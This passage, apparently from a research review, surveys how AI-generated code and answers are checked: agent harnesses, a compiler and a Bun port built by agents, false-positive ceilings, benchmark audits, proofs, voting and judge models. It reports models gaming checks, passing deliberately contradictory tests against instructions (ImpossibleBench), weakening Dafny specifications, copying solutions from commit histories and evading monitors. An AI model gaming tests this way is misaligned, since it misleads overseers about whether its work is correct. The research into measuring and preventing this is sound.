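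Reminders made agents run more commands, but the commands did not always test the right thing. One agent that had to speed up a database query confirmed that the new query returned the same rows, but did not check whether it was fast enough. Checks can also cause damage. When the harness asked an agent to recheck a website deployment, the agent published test pages and left them there, which made the task fail.

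The average gains on SWE-bench Verified are based on few issues and depend heavily on one model, Kimi-K2.7-Code, which gained 14 to 21 points from the critic. Excluding that model lowers the average gains for the four critic designs from 3.9–6.6 points to 1.9–4.8 points. The case for a separate critic is stronger on Terminal-Bench, where the average gains were larger and did not depend on a single model.

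Zou and colleagues asked whether an agent should check every step or only some. Their verifier, a small model with 4 billion parameters, scores each proposed command before the harness runs it. If the score is low, the agent proposes alternatives and the verifier picks one. The verifier is a reward model because it predicts what a command will achieve instead of running it, so the agent gets execution feedback only after the command is chosen.

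On the 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified, this selective checking raised MiniMax-M2.7's success rate from 75.5% to 77.2% and cost 9% more. It compared alternatives at only 3.4% of the steps. When MiniMax-M2.7 judged alternatives at every step instead, its success rate was 75.3% and the cost more than tripled. Selective checking also raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate from 72.6% to 74.3%.

These gains are small compared with the variation between runs, which was about 1.4 points for MiniMax-M2.7 without a verifier. Another version of the verifier compared alternatives at 0.45% of the steps, or about once in every five issues, and still appeared to gain 1.5 points, though some of that may be chance. The finding that checking every step wastes money is much more reliable, because it held for both models and the difference in cost was large.

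Checking can also interfere with an agent's work. In a single run, Zou and colleagues told MiniMax-M2.7 that a verifier would choose among its proposals and asked it to make them varied. Its success rate fell to 70.2%, and its behavior changed most early in a repair, when it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it.

### A compiler with GCC as its reference

Some jobs come with a working program that already shows the right behaviour. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic describes having 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 write a C compiler from scratch. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. The compiler can build version 6.9 of the Linux kernel for three types of processor.

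Compiler test suites provided many separate checks, so different agents could work on different failures. Compiling the kernel was a single pass-or-fail check, so all 16 agents ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established C compiler, and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files the new compiler had compiled, and the script could narrow it down further. Each agent then had a different bug to fix.

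This check needed no formal specification of what each file should do, because GCC already compiled the files correctly. It also narrowed a failure of the whole kernel to a few files.

The agents worked without Carlini's intervention, but he had to design the harness, the tests and the feedback. The compiler has limits that he couldn't remove. For example, it can't produce the 16-bit code that an x86 computer needs to start booting, so GCC has to supply it.

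The agents needed a capable model as well as good checks. According to Carlini, earlier Claude Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 could produce one that passed large test suites but could not compile large real projects.

Passing the tests is also weak evidence that people can maintain the code. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler tools and the Swift language, reviewed the code in *The Claude C Compiler*. He was generally impressed, but argued that design and stewardship become more important as AI automates the writing of code (Lattner, 2026; summarized in Willison, 2026).

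### Moving Bun to another language in 11 days

Jarred Sumner first wrote Bun, a program that runs JavaScript and TypeScript, in the programming language Zig. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 model to move it to Rust. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025, so this is the company's own account of its product.

The agents translated 535,496 lines of Zig in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. They worked in four copies of the repository, with 16 agents in each. They were instructed not to run Cargo, Rust's build tool, or any other slow command, so they had no compiler feedback during this stage. Instead, each change went through two reviews for faults before the agents saved it.

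At the end of the translation, nothing compiled. The agents then fixed the compiler errors one part of the program at a time, which took about 12 hours. Postponing the compiler made sense because the Zig code already defined what each part should do. An agent designing a new program would have had less to work from, and mistakes in one part might have spread to others before anyone noticed.

Sumner used Bun's test suite, with about a million assertions, to check that the new version behaved like the old one, which a successful build couldn't show. The tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so the same tests worked on both versions. Willison (2026) calls this a crucial factor in the rewrite. The tests also predated the port, so they could not contain a misunderstanding that the agents introduced while translating. Where the tests had gaps, the old version was still a reference for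 what the program used to do.

Sumner still spent most of the 11 days watching the agents. He wrote that he read their output himself to look for bugs, and had Claude change the procedure when something went wrong. He also had to decide whether to adopt the result, which added more than a million lines of code. He had not expected the experiment to work, but changed his mind when most of the tests began to pass and he saw how closely the new code matched the old.

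Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June 2026. Sumner says it starts 10% faster on Linux but otherwise "barely anyone noticed". Willison examined his copy of Claude Code and found the version number of a Bun release that was not yet public. This supports the claim that the port was in everyday use, but it can't show how many bugs remain in behaviour the tests don't cover.

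## When the check gives the wrong verdict

Even a test suite as large as Bun's has gaps. These gaps matter more when a system samples many programs and returns one that passes, because each extra sample is another chance for a wrong program to pass.

### The ceiling that false positives set

Suppose a share $p$ of a model's attempts at a problem is correct. The check accepts all of these, along with a share $f$ of the wrong attempts. If the system returns the first accepted attempt, or picks one at random, its answer is correct with probability

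$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

The number of attempts does not appear in this formula. More attempts make the system more likely to have an answer to return, but they don't change the proportion of accepted answers that are right.

If 1% of attempts are correct ($p$) and the check accepts 2% of wrong programs ($f$), a thousand attempts contain about 10 correct programs and 990 wrong ones. The check accepts the 10 correct programs and about 20 of the wrong ones, so the system returns a right answer only about 34% of the time.

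The ceiling takes a while to show. Iyengar derives the chance of returning a correct answer after $k$ attempts, which is the formula above multiplied by the chance that the check has accepted anything at all. For the same $p$ and $f$, the results are:

| Attempts | At least one is correct | The returned answer is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% |
| 100 | 63% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 34% |

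The faulty check lowers the success rate by less than one percentage point with ten attempts per problem, but eliminates two thirds of the possible successes with a thousand. A team that tries out its system with only a few attempts per problem could easily conclude that the tests are good enough.

Hard problems suffer most. A check that accepts 2% of wrong answers multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by 50, whatever the problem. That is plenty if the odds were even to begin with, but not if they were one in a thousand:

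| Share of attempts that are correct | Ceiling if 2% of wrong answers pass | Ceiling if 0.2% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 85% | 98% |
| 1% | 34% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 4.8% | 33% |

To be equally reliable on a problem ten times harder, a system needs a check that lets through about a tenth as many wrong answers. Unfortunately, hard problems also need many attempts.

In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked human experts to re-examine mathematics answers that an automatic verifier had accepted. The share the experts judged wrong rose with the number of attempts needed to produce an accepted answer, from 28% on problems that took two attempts to 35% on those that took three or four and 49% on those that took five to eight. Two language models given the same job found only a quarter to a half as many errors as the experts did.

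False negatives do less damage on their own. If a check never accepts a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, the system needs about twice as many attempts. But the two kinds of error make each other worse. With $p$ = 1% and $f$ = 2%, rejecting half of the correct answers lowers the ceiling from 34% to 20%. A check that rejects every correct answer, such as one based on the wrong median in HumanEval's description, leaves only wrong answers to choose from.

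The ceiling applies to systems that treat all accepted answers alike. AlphaCode's clustering can exceed it if the wrong programs that pass the tests behave differently from one another. Rerunning the same tests doesn't help, because a wrong program that passed once will pass again unless the tests are flaky, like those in *Large Language Monkeys*.

### HumanEval's tests against stricter ones

In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured the ceiling for models that write code. They used HumanEval's own tests as the verifier, then graded the accepted programs with HumanEval+, which adds many more tests. Most models made 200 attempts at each problem.

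One HumanEval problem asks for the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small model, wrote a program that returned them but rounded each one down to a whole number, turning 2.5 into 2. The program passed because HumanEval's tests for this problem contain only whole numbers. It failed on HumanEval+, whose tests include decimals.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. This limits how well many attempts by a weak model can replace a strong one. For many of the models tested, accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so those models couldn't catch up however many attempts they made. Poor tests for particular problems caused most of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval problems in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct.

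Returning nothing is often better than returning a program with a hidden bug. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct answer a value of 1, no answer a value of 0, and a wrong answer a negative value, which they varied for four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When a wrong answer was worth −4, the best number of attempts was at most five for every model, even though making more attempts carried no penalty.

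It may seem odd that later attempts are riskier, since each is an independent draw. The reason is that repeated failure is a sign of a hard problem. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of problems are easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the rest are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the system stops at the first accepted program, these numbers imply:

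| Attempt | Chance that the problem is hard, if all earlier attempts failed the tests | Chance that this attempt is correct and passes | Chance that it is wrong and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |

By the third attempt, the system is more likely to accept a wrong program than a correct one. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two attempts. If it does ten times as much harm, the system shouldn't attempt the problem at all.

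The best number of attempts was often below ten, but it was much higher for Code Llama and Cohere's Command models when wrong answers did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why.

The strongest model in the study was GPT-4o, and newer models make far fewer mistakes on problems as easy as HumanEval's. The study's numbers are therefore out of date, but the formula still applies because newer models also attempt harder tasks, where $p$ is low again. The set-up was also favorable, because people had written the tests and Stroebl and colleagues assumed that the tests never rejected a correct program. A system with a new task often has to write its own tests, and the agents in VerifierBench often wrote checks that rejected everything.

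### Planning around a fallible check

Iyengar repeated the HumanEval analysis in October 2026 with 17 of the same study's models and reported an apparently opposite result. The tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

Both results can be true, because Iyengar measures how often a wrong program passes, while Stroebl and colleagues measure what fraction of the accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is correct on 10% of attempts and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, about 12% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a strong model is correct on 90% of attempts and 31% of its wrong programs pass, only about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs probably pass more often because their mistakes are subtle, such as a missed edge case, whereas a weak model's wrong program may fail on almost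 any input.

So $f$ depends on both the test suite and the model. A team that has measured how many wrong programs pass its tests has to measure again when it switches to a better model.

The ceiling also makes it harder to forecast success from a small trial. A power law fitted to the trial predicts that success will keep growing with more attempts, as coverage does. In Iyengar's simulations with a fallible verifier, this forecast was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for a forecast from the formula that includes the ceiling. With real tests, the formula's advantage shrank to about half a point. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) makes a similar theoretical argument, showing how a model's coverage and a verifier's error rates together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result.

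Once the check has accepted an answer, more attempts at that problem can't improve the expected result, so the system can use its remaining attempts on unsolved problems. Iyengar simulated this on CodeContests, also choosing the model again after each failure. Success rose by about 0.6 points over a fixed plan. The gain was small because most of the problems were too hard for every model tested. The method also doesn't account for the chance that an accepted answer is wrong, which grows as more attempts go to harder problems.

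Giving up on hopeless problems can save a larger share of tokens than of attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (2026) found that wrong answers were longer than correct ones on every set of problems it tested, and that problems with lower success rates led to longer outputs. An attempt at a hopeless problem therefore tends to use more tokens than an attempt at an easy one.

### What OpenAI found in the SWE-bench tests

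HumanEval's functions are a few lines long. Tests for real repositories have further faults, because developers wrote them to confirm one fix, not to judge every possible fix.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 issues. These were the issues that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4%, or 82 issues:

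| Fault | Share of the 138 issues |
|---|---|
| The tests require details of one particular solution | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one issue from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. That name does not appear in the issue description, so a patch that solves the problem with a differently named function fails before any test runs. In another issue, from the mathematics library SymPy, the tests cover three bugs that the developers fixed together, but the benchmark's description covers only one of them.

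The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 SWE-bench Verified issues that OpenAI audited. OpenAI chose issues that o3 often failed, and tests that reject correct patches are concentrated among those. The 82 faulty issues make up 16.4% of the full benchmark, but the audit did not review the 362 issues outside the sample. This selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that accept wrong patches, since those would mostly be among the issues that o3 seemed to solve.

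Faulty tests also favor models that have memorized the fix. If a test requires a name that the issue description doesn't mention, a model can't work it out from the description, but it may have seen the original fix in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 issues that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, in Django, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from Django's release notes. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could also reproduce original fixes or issue texts.

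This casts doubt on the highest scores. Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% leaves about 30 issues unsolved, so the model must have passed at least about 50 of the 82 with faults. It may have passed some by lucky guesses or by reading the surrounding code carefully, but memory probably accounts for part of them.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and later audited that too. The best models' success rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. Agents that could run code in the repositories then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision; 200 were judged broken. Five engineers per task separately reviewed the same 286 and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew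 its recommendation.

Again, most of the faults could make correct work fail, but this audit also found tests that accept incomplete fixes. The engineers named that as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. The gap suggests that missing tests are harder to notice than unreasonable ones, since a missing test lets incomplete work pass and leaves no failed attempts to examine.

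A LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reports another audit, this time of the whole set. It found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because their descriptions were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. That range is lower than OpenAI's figure, but it excludes tasks whose tests are too easy to pass.

### How search finds the flaws in a check

The ceiling formula assumes that false positives are accidents, wrong programs that happen to pass. Selection already makes this problem worse, because a system that keeps only what passes accumulates these programs. A search guided by scores makes it worse still. If the evaluator overrates one kind of program, programs of that kind enter the database, the next attempts start from them, and the search moves towards the error.

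Feedback can have the same effect. A failed test shows the model what output the test requires, and the model can then satisfy that one test without fixing the program. In the formula, $f$ rises as the model learns more about the check, instead of staying fixed. Training on test results can make the model more likely to pass tests this way.

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) measured how often models pass tests by violating the task description. They took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, and changed the tests to contradict the descriptions. In one task, a correct function returns 2 for a certain input, but the changed test requires 3. The instructions told the model to follow the description and to stop if the tests were faulty. Any pass therefore violated the instructions, and a model that always followed them would score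 zero.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks in which one expected value had been changed, but only 2.9% of the equivalent LiveCodeBench tasks. When Zhong and colleagues instead added a test that contradicted an existing one, GPT-5 passed 54% of the SWE-bench tasks. More capable models generally passed more often, although newer Claude models passed less often than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. All of these models date from 2025, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The method is still valuable because nobody has to judge whether a pass was honest.

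The wording of the instructions made a large difference on the short LiveCodeBench problems. With contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 92% of the tasks under loose instructions and 1% under the strictest ones. One loose version told the model to pass all the tests, so a model that did so was arguably obeying, but the rate stayed above 85% without that phrase. On SWE-bench, strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

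Repeated attempts with feedback helped the models both to repair their programs and to get around the tests. The average success rate on the original SWE-bench tasks rose from 80% to 83%, and the average violation rate on the contradictory ones rose from 33% to 38%.

Zhong and colleagues also tried to lower the violation rate on the SWE-bench tasks. Hiding the tests brought it close to zero, but the models then solved fewer of the original tasks. Giving the models read-only access to the tests restored that performance and prevented some violations. When the models could report a faulty task and stop, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's fell much less. Part of the problem seems to be that the harness keeps prompting the model to try again when the honest response is that the task can't be done.

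Language models used as monitors caught 86% to 89% of violations on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where the code is more realistic.

A model can also pass the tests by copying an existing solution. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had stopped using SWE-bench Pro before OpenAI's audit. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company had found that some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. The copied patches may have been correct. The benchmark was supposed to measure whether the models could write them, but the tests could check only the patches themselves.

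### Stronger tests and their limits

The obvious remedy is to add tests. Suppose again that 1% of attempts are correct and 2% of the wrong ones pass. If new tests catch nine out of ten of the wrong attempts that passed, the ceiling given by the formula rises from 34% to 83%. To do this, the new tests have to catch mistakes that the existing ones miss.

More tests also bring more false negatives. Stroebl and colleagues had to drop 28 problems from an extended version of MBPP, another set of simple Python problems, because no model's program that passed the original tests also passed the added ones. The main cause was a fault in how the added tests compared very large numbers. Added tests can also use unusual inputs that the problem description doesn't cover. One HumanEval problem doesn't specify what to do with an empty list, but the extended tests reject programs that report an error instead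 of returning an empty list.

Property-based testing doesn't require the tester to know the right output for each input. The tester states a rule that any correct program must obey, and a tool generates many inputs to look for cases where the program breaks it. For a median function, changing the sign of every number must change the sign of the result. The faulty draft that always returns the upper of the two middle elements breaks this rule, because it gives 6 for [5, 6] but −5 instead of −6 for [−5, −6].

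But a function that returns the average instead of the median also obeys this rule. Like the median, the average stays the same when the list is reordered and rises by 10 when every number rises by 10. Each property excludes some wrong programs, but finding a set that excludes all the likely mistakes takes thought.

Differential testing runs two programs on the same inputs and looks for disagreements. The brute-force programs that o3 wrote for itself, GCC in Carlini's compiler project and the old version of Bun all served as the second program. The method works best when the second program is trustworthy and written by someone else, because two authors are unlikely to misread the task in the same way. For most new features, no such program exists.

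Withheld tests protect against a system that adapts to the tests it can see. This protection gradually weakens if the system learns the withheld tests' results and can try again, because each verdict reveals something about the tests. A system that submits a hundred revisions to a hidden test suite and keeps the one that passes is searching against that suite. The safest arrangement is probably to let the system use one set of tests freely and run another set once, at the end, though the final set will also have gaps.

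### Proving a program correct

A proof can cover the inputs that tests miss. To prove that a program always meets its specification, Dafny's verifier usually needs hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the example of a function that looks for a value x in an array and returns its position. If x isn't there, the function returns the length of the array. The specification has three conditions:

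- The result lies between 0 and the length of the array.
- If the result is less than the length, the element at that position is x.
- No element before that position is x.

The last condition is easy to forget because the other two seem to describe a successful search. Without it, a function that always returns the length, and so never finds anything, would satisfy the specification, and the verifier would be correct to certify it. The length is in the permitted range, and the condition about finding x never applies.

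A model under pressure to pass can exploit this by weakening the specification. It can also tell the verifier to assume what needs proving, much as `sorry` does in Lean. Ma and colleagues trained models on the verifier's feedback and guarded against both tricks by comparing each submission's specification with the original and checking for unproved assumptions. A program that fails either check scores below an honest but incomplete proof. These checks are much more reliable than a monitor that must judge whether ordinary code is honest, because the original specification is fixed and the ways to assume something in Dafny are known.

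The method was also tested on issues from SWE-bench Verified. For each issue, a specification describes the behaviour that a fix requires, and the model writes a small Python program and a proof that the program meets the specification. After training, a model proved all the programs in the held-out set, up from 56.3%. In a separate setting, the model also had to submit a patch for the real repository, and its patches passed the project's withheld tests on 72.5% of the issues, up from 59.6%.

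The proof applies only to the small program, not to the repository, so a valid proof does not guarantee a working patch. Some of the failures may also be due to faulty tests, since OpenAI found many of them in the benchmark these issues come from.

Someone still has to get the specification right. In this set, the median specification is 117 lines long, compared with 16 in a collection of textbook-style Dafny programs. Yin (2026), in *Grading the Graders*, argues that a verdict is only as good as the source of the requirement behind it, and that many checks confirm the answers a program gives without detecting those it leaves out. In the SymPy issue in OpenAI's audit, for example, the function was supposed to find every solution of a certain kind of equation, but it missed the solution zero. A check that substituted each returned solution into the equation would not have detected the omission.

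## Choosing among attempts when nothing can be run

Many tasks have no test, proof checker or formal specification. A system that has written twenty replies to a patient's question, or twenty proofs in ordinary English, still has to return one. It can pick the most common answer, or have a model score or review them all. Both methods rely on the same kind of model that wrote the answers, so the same errors can affect both the answers and the choice among them.

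Emadi separates the two things such a system needs. Let $C_n$ be the coverage of $n$ attempts at a problem, and $r_n$ the chance that the system picks a correct answer when there is at least one. The chance that it returns a correct answer is

$$A_n = C_n r_n.$$

In Emadi's example, each attempt uses one unit of a 12-unit budget and is correct 20% of the time. The less accurate of two selectors uses another 0.1 units per attempt and, if any attempt is correct, picks a correct one 65% of the time. The more accurate selector uses 0.8 units per attempt and succeeds 95% of the time. With the first selector, the budget allows ten attempts and the system returns a correct answer 58% of the time. With the second, the budget allows only six attempts, but the system returns a correct answer 70% of the time. The example keeps each selector's success rate, $r_n$, fixed, but in practice it can rise or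 fall as the number of attempts grows.

### Votes and confidence

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, returns the most common final answer. Like AlphaCode's clustering, it fails when one mistake is more common than the right answer. If 20% of attempts are right and 35% share one mistake, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to return that mistake, even though twenty attempts have a 99% chance of including a correct answer. This is one reason selection stalled on the MATH problems in *Large Language Monkeys* while coverage kept rising.

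Votes also require answers that a program can compare. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues, 2026) tests an alternative that uses the model's own token probabilities. Entropy measures how widely those probabilities are spread over the possible continuations at each token. The method takes the median entropy over the last part of each attempt and returns the attempt with the lowest value. In effect, it picks the answer that the model was most confident about while finishing it.

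These are some of the results for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. AIME and HMMT are American school mathematics contests.

| Benchmark | One attempt | Most common answer | Most confident ending | Any of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | 50.0% | 65.8% | 54.2% | 83.3% |
| HMMT 2026 | 28.5% | 29.5% | 34.8% | 52.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science | 42.3% | 44.1% | 47.7% | 79.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 19.0% | 18.2% | 21.5% | 35.0% |
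| Average of all seven benchmarks | 38.8% | 46.0% | 44.1% | 66.8% |

On average, voting closes about a quarter of the gap between one attempt and full coverage, and confidence closes about a fifth. The coverage figure for GPQA is somewhat misleading, because the questions are multiple-choice and 32 random guesses would almost always include the right option.

On the hardest quarter of the AIME 2026 problems, the most common of 16 answers was right 3.6% of the time, compared with 5.6% for a single attempt. That quarter contains only seven or eight problems, so the difference could be chance, but we would expect it when one wrong answer is more common than the right one.

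Confidence is an even weaker guide when a good answer must meet several criteria at once. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions with a list of criteria for each answer, choosing the most confident reply lowered the score by 1.5%. A confident reply can still omit something a doctor would want included. In an engineering design test, a model was given pictures of three-dimensional parts and wrote programs to draw them. Choosing by confidence raised the average overlap with the true shape from 0.41 to 0.45 on unfamiliar parts, but the best of 128 attempts averaged 0.83.

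Giannone and colleagues had more success using confidence to prune unfinished attempts. Their system writes 16 solutions in parallel and, at intervals, replaces uncertain ones with copies of confident ones. On the same hard AIME 2026 problems, this raised the average attempt's success rate from 5.6% to 14.7%. Over three years of AIME problems, the average gain was 6.1 points.

### When the highest score is a mistake

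A reward model can rank answers that have nothing in common. The standard procedure, best-of-N, draws N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Its weakness is that it selects for extreme scores, which can come from either an excellent answer or a large scoring error.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct. One in a thousand is wrong in a way that fools the reward model completely, so it scores higher than any correct answer. All the other wrong answers score lower than the correct ones. Best-of-N then returns a correct answer only if the batch contains at least one correct answer and none of the misleading ones. With $q$ for the misleading share and $p$ for the correct share, the probability is

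$$(1-q)^N-(1-q-p)^N.$$

| Answers scored | Chance that the top-scored one is correct |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 30 | 93% |
| 100 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 37% |

This reward model would look excellent in a trial with 30 answers per problem. With 1,000 answers, the batch almost certainly contains correct ones, but it usually contains a misleading one too. In Emadi's formula, $C_n$ has reached 100% and $r_n$ has fallen to 37%. A unit test with false positives behaves better because it treats all accepted programs alike, so success levels off instead of falling.

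Real reward models make errors of every size, so the decline may come much later or not at all. But the problem is general enough that Emadi's review, drawing on a 2025 analysis of best-of-N, also warns that sampling more answers can amplify reward hacking, the selection of answers that score well without being good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, also notes that a weak verifier may pick a confidently wrong answer from a larger set.

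### Judges that make the same mistakes

A general-purpose language model can also act as a judge, with no special training. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from Sudoku to social science. The judge reads a problem and an answer, reasons about them, and ends with "correct" or "incorrect". They measured its usefulness as

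$$\text{gain} = \text{share of accepted answers that are correct} - \text{share of all answers that are correct}.$$

If a model is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers its judge accepts are right, the judge can raise accuracy by at most 15 points. More resampling can't raise it further because a quarter of the accepted answers are still wrong. False positives limit tests in the same way.

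Judging helped most when the answers came from a different family of models, less when they came from the judge's own family, and least when they were the judge's own. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from other models in their family. This makes sense if a judge evaluates an answer partly by solving the problem again, because it will probably repeat a mistake that it or a related model made and find that the answers agree. Judging helped more on mathematical and logical problems than on factual ones, where there may be no working to check and a judge that hasn't learned the fact can only guess.

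Yin argues that a second language model is external to the first but not independent of it, since both make similar errors. The results of Lu and colleagues suggest that independence is a matter of degree, and that a judge from another model family is independent enough to be useful.

Judges also tend to be too generous. In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026), the small model Qwen2.5-7B accepted 93% of its correct answers to mathematics problems, but also a large number of its wrong ones. *When Verification Fails* (2026) traces such errors to judges' tendency to check only the most prominent requirement, so they can accept an answer that meets it but breaks a less obvious one.

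Several weak judges can make a strong one if their mistakes differ. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If one answer in ten is correct, only a third of the answers it accepts are correct. If three such judges err independently and all of them must accept, 73% of correct answers pass and 0.8% of wrong ones do, so 91% of accepted answers are correct. If the three judges make all the same mistakes, that share stays at a third. Weaver, a system from 2025, combines many judges and reward models, giving more weight to those it estimates to be accurate.

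A rubric, which lists what a good answer must contain, gives a judge something more definite to check. Giannone and colleagues showed a second copy of the model the rubric for each HealthBench question and used that copy to steer the first. Scores on questions that needed complex replies rose by 26.5%, and the overall score rose by 4.8%. But the same rubrics graded the replies, so the system had something like an answer key, and a clinic won't have an expert's rubric for each new question.

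### Self-correction without outside feedback

Models can become less accurate when they review and revise their own answers without outside feedback. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, look for problems in the answer, and answer again. After two rounds, GPT-4's accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 89.0%, and Llama 2's from 62.0% to 36.5%. On multiple-choice questions about common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 41.8%.

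Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the answer key to stop revising once the answer was right. With this help, GPT-3.5 reached 89.7% on the common-sense questions. That isn't very impressive on a multiple-choice test, where a model that is told whenever it is wrong can find the answer by elimination.

Poor initial instructions had inflated other results. An earlier study reported that self-correction raised the score on a writing task with strict requirements from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirements properly at the start, the first answer scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. In their tests on GSM8K, a debate among three copies of GPT-3.5 scored 83.0% after two rounds, while a simple vote among the same number of answers scored 88.2%.

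Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning*, compared self-critique with a sound verifier, one that never gives a wrong verdict. They chose puzzles that a short program can check, so they could replace the program with GPT-4 and keep everything else the same. In Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it must find a sequence of moves that rearranges a stack of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle described in misleading words.

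GPT-4 attempted 100 puzzles of each kind, with up to 15 rounds of feedback:

| Method | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |
| GPT-4 reviews its own answers | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Sound verifier reports only "wrong" | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Sound verifier reports the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
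| Up to 15 fresh answers, sound verifier picks | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |

When GPT-4 critiqued its own graph colourings, its errors were mostly rejections of correct answers. It rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, often because it reported connections that did not exist, and the system then moved on to worse answers. A program avoids these errors by comparing the colours at the two ends of each connection.

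Stechly and colleagues conclude that the content of the feedback hardly matters, and that most of the gain comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Three of the four columns support this. But in Blocksworld, reporting the first error raised success from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% for fresh answers. The model can probably repair an impossible move more easily than a bad colouring, where changing one point can create a conflict elsewhere.

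### Better instructions and reasoning models

Blocksworld was also the one puzzle on which GPT-4's self-critique helped, and later work improved greatly on that result. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues used self-critique to raise Gemini 1.5 Pro's success rate on puzzles with three to five blocks from 49.8% to 89.3%. With a sound verifier in place of the self-critique, the rate was only slightly higher, at 91.5%.

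Most of the improvement came from the instructions for the critique, which include the rules of the puzzle. For each move in turn, the model has to look up the conditions, check that they hold, and write down the new arrangement of blocks. A checking program does the same, but the model carries out the steps in words. On puzzles with three to seven blocks, up to ten rounds of this critique raised success from 56% to 79.5%. Without the step-by-step procedure and the rules, success reached 64.0%, and without the instruction to verify each action, it reached 57.5%.

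The method therefore needs a task with exact rules that the model can follow reliably. Even then, it scored 79.5% on the larger puzzles, compared with 92.7% for a sound verifier, because the critique accepted some wrong plans. The best result on the smaller puzzles also relied on five votes per critique and on worked examples of critiques that Bohnet and colleagues had checked with a validator.

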